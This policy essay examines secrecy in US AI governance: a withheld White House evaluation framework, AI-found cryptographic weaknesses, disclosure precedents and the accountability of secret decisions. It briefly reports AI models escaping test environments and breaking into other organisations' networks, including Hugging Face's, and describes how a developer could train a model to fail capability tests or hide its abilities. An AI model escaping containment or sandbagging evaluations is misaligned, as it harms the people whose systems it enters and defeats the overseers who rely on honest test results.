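Few people have read the White House AI framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. In early August, officials presented the final text at a meeting with selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so even these companies have been relying on memory. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia also know the details. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out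 of the discussions.

The White House has said little about why it will not publish the framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast" it. The Daily Signal reports two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document was still changing. National security may justify hiding parts of the document. The second defence is weak, because governments often publish drafts and interim rules, and companies already had to plan around this version.

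By Thompson's standard, the government handled the secrecy of the test and the threshold properly, because anyone could read Executive Order 14409, which classified them, and criticise that choice. The order did not classify the rest of the framework, but the government decided to withhold that too. The public learned of this decision from an anonymous official, who gave no reason.

### Attempts to get it published

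On 3 August, in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority, who makes the decisions and how a company can appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued that secrecy harms security, because customers who cannot predict when an American model might become unavailable may switch to Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the U.S. government suspended Fable and Mythos. That may show the effect of the suspension, but it does not show that customers would have reacted differently if the rules had been published.

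The 28 signatories of the coalition letter that ARI helped lead in September made a similarly moderate request. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, and asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write a law on frontier models without having seen the administration's rules for them.

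The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and sued on 1 September. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the group argued that new models were already passing through the review, so a late release would not help anyone who had to act sooner. Those people included a California state senator whose colleagues were about to vote on their own AI standards.

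*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government's first response was 132 pages with nearly all the useful text blacked out. On 30 October the government refused to release the AI evaluation framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is a separate document. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

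The government had to supply an index of the withheld records with its refusal. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that no part of it could be separated out and released, so officials treated all seven layers as one. It is hard to believe that disclosing a deadline or the name of an office would endanger the country, especially when the published order already contains the 30-day limit.

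Officials relied partly on the exemption for national security, which covers only classified information, though in August they had described the framework as unclassified. They may have since classified all or part of it, but they have not publicly explained the change. They also relied on an exemption for internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. This is a reasonable ground for withholding a draft, but less so for a finished framework that officials have already shown to companies. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

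The index also revealed that 28 of the 30 withheld records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had been cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The messages make it harder to believe the White House's July denial that it approves releases, although the officials might only have been approving names that the companies had proposed. The officials say the names come from confidential customer lists, which is a fair reason to withhold some names but does not justify withholding the criteria for clearing them.

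### Five questions for the framework

De Mooy accepts that the government may review powerful models before release. She proposes judging any framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could use it to answer five questions. Outsiders can answer very little so far:

1. What makes a model covered? The reported definition leaves its two main terms undefined.
2. How long can a review last? The order sets a limit of 30 days but does not say what happens if officials want longer. De Mooy would let the developer release the model when time runs out, unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop it.
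3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria? The government has withheld the names and published no criteria.
4. How can a developer challenge a decision? Nothing is public. De Mooy wants written reasons and an appeal to a different authority.
5. What will the public be told? De Mooy asks for at least yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

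The government has been moving away from answering the last question. CAISI used to publish reports on the models it tested. It has stopped, and Congress began asking why in August, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

Officials could answer all of De Mooy's questions without revealing a test item, though they would have to keep to any deadline or criterion they published. Some may prefer to judge each model case by case, which is understandable when the technology is changing this quickly. But Fuller's point about officials ignoring their own rules applies here. Officials with that freedom could clear one company's model in a week and hold up a rival's for a month, and nobody outside could tell whether the difference was due to the models or to the companies' political connections.

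### Whether a voluntary framework has to be public

A defender of the White House could reply that Fuller and Rawls were writing about rules people must obey, and that companies are free to ignore this framework. Private contracts are often confidential without being considered secret laws.

This reply is weak because the framework affects more than just the companies that had read it. Customers and would-be trusted partners never agreed to it, and the June events gave companies a reason to fear refusing.

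Secrecy is a particular problem for voluntary schemes, because companies are unlikely to join one they know nothing about. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that firms left out of the briefing will not submit their models for review. Some of those firms may have models that officials would want to test, in which case secrecy makes the country less safe.

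Secrecy also hides gaps in the framework. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Axios later learned that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm that a model causes before its release. Outsiders could criticise this omission only because someone leaked it, much as Sagar would predict, and there may be other gaps that nobody has leaked.

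### Whether public tests can be gamed

Officials do have a good reason to hide the test items. A developer that wants to avoid government review has a reason to score low, and if it knew the exact tasks, it could train its model to fail them and leave its other hacking abilities untouched. Publishing the tasks would also show foreign spies which attacks American officials fear, and perhaps which systems they think are weak.

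Universities publish the syllabus, pass mark and appeals procedure for an exam, but not the questions. The government could do the same by publicly naming a category of ability, such as taking over a company's network without help, and drawing new secret tasks from it for each model. A developer that wanted a low score would then have to make its model worse at the whole category, which would make the model safer, or train it to hide its ability. The developer could also try to hide the ability if the threshold were secret.

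Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, makes the same distinction. The Daily Signal quotes him as saying that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works.

A public threshold would help developers even if they never saw the tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secret test has 100 tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 50. A developer writes practice tasks of the same difficulty, and its model solves 30% of them. If the tasks are independent, the model has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of reaching the threshold, so the developer can plan its launch without worrying about a review. A model that solves 48% of the practice tasks has about a 38% chance of being covered, so its developer would know to contact the government early. Neither developer could estimate these chances if the threshold were secret.

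Publishing the threshold would let a developer aim for 49, and such a model would be almost as dangerous as one that scored 50. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing a lower score, say 40, above which they would examine a model more closely and give written reasons for each decision. De Mooy similarly suggests a public measure that developers could use to judge whether to expect a review, with classified tests for the review itself. She warns against relying only on the computing power used in training, because later adjustments can make a model much more capable with little additional computing power.

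Some organizations already practice this kind of openness. OpenAI publishes a definition of its "Critical" threshold, and AISI reports how many steps an attack on a simulated network requires and how many a model completed. Neither disclosure includes instructions for carrying out an attack.

Outsiders still cannot judge whether a test is any good if its tasks are secret. A bad test could miss a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one, and auditors with clearance could report only that they were satisfied. Thompson's idea of a time limit would help. Officials could publish old tasks once they have replaced them and the makers of any affected software have fixed the flaws involved. Researchers could then run the tasks on models already on sale and find out whether the test had measured what officials thought it did.

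## When dangerous discoveries may be withheld

A discovery is harder to keep secret than a test. A test written by officials stays secret unless someone leaks it, but if one laboratory finds a weakness in a code, any other laboratory could find it too. People who rely on the code are exposed whether or not they have heard about the weakness.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or just an idea. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible can help others repeat it. After Hiroshima, for example, every government knew that a nuclear bomb programme could succeed.

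Drawing attention to a fact can also be dangerous, even if the fact is already public. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

A warning that leaves out the details can still do harm. If a government announces that a widely used code has a weakness, hostile codebreakers learn that it is worth looking for. But if the government says nothing, the people who depend on the code have no reason to replace it.

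### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose weighing these effects by asking how much a publication would add to what attackers and defenders can do. Attackers gain little if they already know the contents or would soon have worked them out, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use them. Defenders gain a lot if publication brings more people to work on a solution, and a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

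Publishing a flaw in a web browser often favours defenders, because the browser's maker can send a fix to every user within days. No similar fix exists for people's trust in a familiar voice on the telephone, so publishing a better way to fake voices probably favours attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed their views on openness from software security, where disclosure often helps defenders, and that the same conclusion may not hold for AI.

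### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland figured out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works, using interviews and unclassified sources. *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, planned to print his article, and the government sued to stop it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists (lawyers call it "born secret"), even if a private citizen thinks of it without seeing a classified document.

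Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war, which would make that freedom useless. However, this reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons, even if it was very unlikely to help anyone build one.

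The order bound the magazine but could not stop other people from working out similar ideas on their own. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much the same ideas, and the government dropped its case. By then the lawsuit had turned an article in a small magazine into national news. No appeals court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

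Nobody has shown that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. Building one also takes plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industry, which governments can guard much better than an idea. Using a method of breaking codes takes only computers, though perhaps a great many, so preventing its misuse depends more on keeping the method secret.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made altered versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. That December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

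Public health laboratories needed those details to know which mutations to look for in birds, so that they could spot a dangerous strain early. Many of these laboratories were in countries where the virus was circulating, and officials found no workable way to share the details only with them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publishing them in full, though the vote on Fouchier's was 12–6. Both appeared by June.

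Sharing details with only the right people requires a list of those people and a secure way to reach them, and both take longer to set up than a journal can delay publication. The episode also shows that a pause can last much longer than planned. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

### Deadlines for software flaws

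People who find software flaws usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing. The practice grew out of a long dispute, because some companies left flaws unrepaired for years when researchers kept quiet, while immediate publication exposed users who had no way to protect themselves.

A deadline is a compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it immediately. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. In 2025 the team also began a trial of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline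 expires.

Flaws in cryptography can take longer to repair. In February 2017 Czech researchers told the chipmaker Infineon that some of its chips generated weak keys. In October they announced the flaw and released a tool that let anyone test a key, and about two weeks later they published the method. Estonia had put the chips in about 750,000 identity cards and had to renew the cards' security certificates. That flaw was one company's mistake, but if the weakness were in the mathematics itself, no single company could issue a repair or be held to a deadline.

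### The encryption findings of December 2026

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which uses calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result. RSA, one of the most common systems, relies on this difficulty, and others rely on a similar problem involving elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements that rely on different mathematics.

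In late 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

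By then the public had heard several conflicting accounts. On 30 November Anthropic had published unrelated papers about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The main result was a theoretical attack that needs a quantum computer and is slower than existing methods for keys of realistic size. Two days later the NSA issued its own warning, but NSA officials also signed a much calmer statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

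| Statement | On the danger | On what to do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA notice, 2 December | A "significant threat" | Operators of military and intelligence systems should "immediately accelerate" their upgrades |
| Three agencies, 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Industry and government should upgrade quickly, together |
| Technology companies, late on 2 December | Support for the NSA's call | Everyone should change over "as soon as possible" |
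| OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 December | No "immediate threat to the public" | Follow the NSA's steps |

The statements are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but a reader who saw only one could easily be misled. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the NSA's warning with Anthropic's lattice papers. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA's technical guidance did not resolve this disagreement. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had weakened them.

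The best outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery "new" and "valid" after a briefing from the NSA. He too saw no immediate threat.

### The request to suspend the research

The NSA also wanted to limit the research itself, according to several news reports. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their work on cryptography, and the NSA did not immediately reply when AFP asked about this (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The Financial Times described a request that would let some work continue, but only through tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to the summary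 in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

Axios reported that Google received a request too, and that it was unclear which companies had complied. A Turkish summary of that report, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, adds that the companies had told officials they could not yet break current encryption but might be getting close, if they used enough computing power.

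Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, especially when defenders need time. But she argues that people trust modern codes because experts have spent decades trying in public to break them, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical idea. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field's growth, though her argument does not depend on it.

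OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their statement and wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is probably true, but a pause could still delay those discoveries if the American companies are well ahead and their results tend to leak, giving defenders time they need. CBS News notes that thieves might steal any new codebreaking method from the companies that found it, a risk that does not arise until the discovery is made.

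The companies' better argument, in the same statement, is that they test models for this ability before release. If they stopped, they might unknowingly sell a model that could break codes. The small-team version of the request would let the testing continue while reducing the number of people who could leak a method. The companies should accept it, provided that the NSA only advises on security and does not decide which questions they may study. A complete suspension would need an end date, because the flu researchers' 60-day pause shows how easily a pause can grow.

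### What defenders can do without the details

A hospital cannot repair a flaw in its software without knowing where the flaw is, but it can protect itself against the withheld weaknesses by switching to post-quantum cryptography, which does not share them. Many organisations have started switching. Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption protects 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

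More detail would still help an organisation decide what to replace first. A bank may have thousands of systems that use several different algorithms, and it can't change them all in a month. Sabah's *NSA'dan OpenAI ve Anthropic'e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that the large technology companies officials briefed, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, asked the government for more information. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" but could not give all the details yet (quoted in The Straits Times' *Do not ignore this*). An engineer who wants money for an expensive upgrade has to persuade her directors with statements like his, and they can answer that three government agencies see no immediate and widespread threat.

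Disclosing the name of the affected algorithm is less dangerous than disclosing the method of attacking it, but attackers who knew the name would know where to look. They may already be able to guess it from what well-informed companies do. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, includes a timeline which reports that on 3 December Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. This doesn't prove that the discovery concerns P-256, since a quantum computer would threaten that curve anyway. But a foreign intelligence agency will study such announcements closely, while a small hospital probably won't notice them. Officially withholding the name therefore protects people less as the briefed companies reveal more through their own upgrades.

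### What the methods would give attackers

The case for withholding the methods is much stronger. Attackers could use a published method at once, but upgrading the cryptography takes years, partly because some devices have it built in at the factory and their owners will have to replace the hardware. Disclosure is easier to justify for a browser flaw because the repair spreads quickly.

Some of the harm has no repair at all. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they are able to. A new code protects tomorrow's messages but does nothing for a recording of last year's. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay private, y the years until its owner changes to a safe code, and z the years until attackers can break the old one. Some of the information will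 be exposed if:

x + y > z

Suppose a clinic must keep its records private for 20 years and needs four years to upgrade its encryption. A record sent just before the upgrade is safe only if nobody can break the old code for 24 years from now. The clinic can upgrade faster, but it cannot shorten the 20 years or protect records that someone has already copied. Publishing a method for breaking the old code would let people read those copies sooner, so withholding the method is the only protection left for them.

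One good reason for the companies to withhold a method that is not an immediate threat is that cryptographers regularly improve on one another's attacks, so a method that is too slow today may be fast enough after a few more papers. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe could reasonably assume that many attackers could not use difficult research, but an attacker can now ask an AI model to explain a proof, turn it into a program and look for improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with this, but those safeguards do not apply to open-weight models or to foreign companies.

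Wrongly withholding a method is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because the companies cannot take back a published method. These reasons justified withholding the methods in December. They are weaker reasons for withholding the algorithm's name, and they hardly apply to the dates of discovery.

### How soon others might find the same weakness

A secret protects people only until an attacker makes the same discovery, which can take a long time. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a code that became an American standard found a powerful way of attacking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew of it and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM strengthened its code against the attack, and about 15 years passed before the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it.

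AI seems to have shortened such delays considerably. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had broken the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using GPT-5.6 had attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical route. Two rival companies also found the withheld weaknesses separately within a few months. They have not said whether they found exactly the same ones, but they warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

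Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile group has a 3% chance each month of finding the method. The chance that it has found it is 17% after six months (1 − 0.97^6) and 77% after four years (1 − 0.97^48). Secrecy then protects people well for the first few months but poorly by the end, and in practice the monthly chance will probably rise as models improve. The argument that other people will soon make the same discovery is therefore a reason to upgrade quickly while the secret still works, and not to plan on keeping it for years.

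Nobody was using the HAWK scheme yet, so Anthropic could publish the attack on it without endangering anyone, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's competition the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. If Anthropic had kept quiet, NIST might have approved a broken scheme as a standard.

### Who gains from knowing first

The NSA's two jobs, protecting American codes and breaking foreign ones, conflict here. A weakness that most of the world has not yet repaired is useful to the agency, and so is the encrypted foreign data that intelligence agencies have already stored. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of IBM's code, explained in 1994 that publishing the secret attack would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. This reason for secrecy rests on American advantage, not on protecting users elsewhere, such as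 a hospital in Madrid.

The NSA has kept a software flaw secret for too long before. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft, according to the Washington Post. Someone stole the agency's attack code and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft fixed the flaw. In May, criminals or spies used the code in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts, many of which had not installed the fix.

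In December 2026 the agency instead urged everyone to upgrade, although it will lose some of its own access to foreign messages as a result. That counts in its favour, but the agency may still have other uses for the methods in the meantime. The joint statement also does not specify what the government may do with what the companies told it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also benefit, because they know what to fear and can secure their own critical systems first. They plan to finish upgrading in the first half of 2027, while President Trump's June order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to upgrade their most important systems. The announcement was also good publicity, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public in November. Bitcoin fell sharply in the week of the warnings while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not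 ending*. Anyone who knew how severe the problem was could have made a fortune, so the briefed organisations should forbid their staff to trade on what they learn.

### When the secret should end

The joint statement gives no date or condition for publishing the methods. The companies partly met Dennis Thompson's standard that a decision to keep a secret should be made openly, because they told everyone that they were withholding something. But an open-ended secret is harder to accept, because upgrades always have stragglers and the companies may never publish if they wait for the last one.

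As in coordinated disclosure, the companies could set the disclosure date at the start, though ninety days would be far too short to change the whole internet's cryptography. They could name the affected algorithm once the main browsers, operating systems and cloud services have stopped depending on it, and publish the methods at a fixed later date, such as the end of 2028. Anyone who wanted an extension would have to give a specific reason, such as a type of medical device that still cannot be upgraded. If there were evidence that attackers were already using the weakness, the companies should warn people within days, as Project Zero does, and name the algorithm at once.

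A long deadline helps only if people use the time. As with the flaws that Glasswing's partners found, there may be too few people to make the repairs. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the change will be hardest for organisations that run critical infrastructure but lack the money or staff to move quickly. If a government withholds the details from these organisations to protect the public, it should help pay for their upgrades.

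Companies could publish the dates of discovery much sooner. A rival might learn from them how long such a search takes, but the public would also learn how long the companies and officials knew before they warned anyone. If the companies won't publish the dates, they can at least publish a hash of the document that records them, which would make it impossible to change the dates later. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can recover the text from it. A company that publishes the hash today can reveal the document in 2028 and prove that it existed today.

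Publishing a hash of a withheld document requires care, because anyone who guesses the text can check the guess against the hash. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice research, posted a hash of the main paper's title, and by the next morning someone had worked it out. Adding a long random number to the document before calculating the hash prevents such guessing.

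### Who can confirm that secrecy is needed

Anthropic handled its lattice research differently. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that in November Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers as well as to the government. More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group and published their own assessment on the day the papers came out, judging that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards. Rumours had spread while the drafts were private, and some critics blamed Anthropic's secrecy for a needless panic. The panic about lattices passed once people could read the papers and the independent assessment.

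Nobody has announced a similar review of the withheld weaknesses. Whitehouse's statement shows that the discovery is real, but he did not say that the methods had to stay secret. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British agency that, like the NSA, also breaks codes. The public has to take the need for secrecy on the word of two companies and two intelligence agencies.

The companies could prove some of their claims without revealing the methods. When Mythos broke HAWK, it recovered working keys from public challenges, and anyone could check the keys without knowing how Mythos found them. OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise solve a challenge on a smaller version of the affected code, faster than any published method allows. This would reveal which code they had weakened, so they would have to wait until they were ready to name it, or show the result only to a few outside cryptographers who had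 agreed to keep it secret.

Those cryptographers should include some from outside the United States and some with no financial ties to either company. They could judge whether the post-quantum standards are free of the weakness, since all the advice to upgrade depends on that. They could also judge whether naming the algorithm would now help defenders more than attackers, a question the companies and the NSA are poorly placed to decide alone.

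The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked the companies to report what they tried, which codes resisted and how much effort they spent on each. These reports would endanger almost nobody, because attackers would mostly learn which codes are not worth attacking. The reports would also show a hospital choosing a new system which codes had survived a serious attack by the strongest models. Independent cryptographers cannot easily do this work themselves, because the companies' new safeguards will stop the commercial models from helping with attacks on widely used codes. Vetted researchers should therefore get access without those safeguards, as security testers looking for software flaws already do.

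## How secret decisions can be held to account

Outside cryptographers who review a withheld discovery can disagree with the company that made it, but they cannot make the company act on their view. Accountability requires someone who can. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between a decision-maker and a forum, which is a body entitled to judge the decision, such as a court or a parliament. The relationship works as a sequence:

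1. The decision-maker explains and justifies the decision to the forum.
2. The forum asks questions and checks the answers.
3. The forum judges whether the decision was right.
4. The decision-maker may face consequences, such as a fine, dismissal or an order to reverse the decision.

Secrecy harms accountability most by making it hard to question officials' explanations. A senator with a security clearance can hear officials explain why they held back an AI model, but she can't ask an outside expert whether the explanation is true. Secrecy can also protect officials from consequences, because if she decides they were wrong, she may not be allowed to tell voters.

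Strengthening one step does little to make up for the failure of another. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, together they would correct about 41% of mistakes (0.8^4). If secrecy cut the success rate of questioning to 20%, the share corrected would fall to about 10%, and even certain punishment would raise it only to about 13%. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that officials who keep their reasons secret should let someone capable question them, and that tougher penalties are a poor substitute.

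### Committees and courts that can see secrets

The NSA, which now decides which models count as covered frontier models, once ran a secret programme that tested oversight by both committees and courts. From 2006 it collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The records included who called whom and when, but not what they said.

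Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme. At a public hearing in March 2013 one of them, Senator Ron Wyden, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so, because the programme was classified. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order to journalists.

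The secret court had more power than the committees. In 2009, after the government admitted that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules for years, a judge made the agency get approval for individual searches. But the court relied on officials to report their own violations, and it normally heard only the government's side. Once the programme was public, its opponents could sue in an ordinary court, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. Congress then ended the bulk collection and arranged for outside lawyers to present other arguments to the secret court.

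The intelligence committees could read the NSA's classified threshold for AI models, question the people who apply it and threaten the agency's budget. They are less useful when their members lack technical staff, or belong to the president's party and don't want to embarrass him. That reluctance will ease in January because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the White House in August could only ask for answers, but their party's committee chairs will soon be able to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a long list of promised investigations. It also reports that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees, so expertise in Congress may stay scattered.

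Judges can overturn a decision, which a committee can't do alone, but they often defer to officials about secrets. In 1953 the US Supreme Court, without reading the Air Force's report on a bomber crash, let the Air Force withhold it from the widows of three men who died. The report became public about half a century later. It described poor maintenance, and the families found no military secrets in it.

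Britain lets security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, see secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. They normally can't discuss the case with that person once they have seen the evidence. This would be a serious handicap in a dispute about an AI model, because the developer's engineers are most likely to spot a mistake.

### Evaluators and Britain's place in the queue

Senators and judges cannot tell from a file whether a model can break into a network, but a third-party evaluator with access to the model can test it. The main public evaluator in the United States is CAISI, whose agreements with developers are voluntary and cover unclassified tests, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it is badly placed to contradict the department's decisions to restrict a model.

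Britain's AISI is independent of Washington, but it also depends on developers' goodwill. In September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

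AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had still tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Mythos 5.1. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so developers could again share models with AISI early (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

Testing models first in the US for a short period is defensible, because a model may reveal flaws in American systems that officials need time to repair. But the September request had no announced time limit, so officials could have delayed a second opinion until after a release. That opinion matters most when the US government has a political reason to exaggerate or play down a danger. The two institutes could avoid the delay by testing at the same time, or the White House could promise AISI access after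 a fixed number of days. For now, AISI's access depends on whether the officials who withdrew the request make it again.

Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), the European Commission can demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if this information doesn't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

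A voluntary Code of Practice (2025) explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. They also promise to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with few safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

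European regulators may still have trouble evaluating the models that raise the hardest questions. The EU AI Act mainly covers models put on the European market, so a developer can avoid an evaluation by not selling there. It also exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

### Whom the auditors answer to

Evaluators test models, whereas auditors check whether a company follows its rules. The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September relies heavily on auditing. Each company promised four layers of control:

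- internal controls on what its models can do, including measures to stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories had reason to worry about their controls, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic alone had four cases of models entering other organisations' systems without permission. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

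The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. The White House says each company will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance (CNA, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

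Under the US AI accord, auditors answer to the board of the company that hires them. The government does not appoint an auditor, and the accord does not set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full, do not require anyone to publish an audit or send it to a regulator. In Bovens's terms, the company's managers have to explain themselves to the board, but the company does not have to explain itself to anyone outside.

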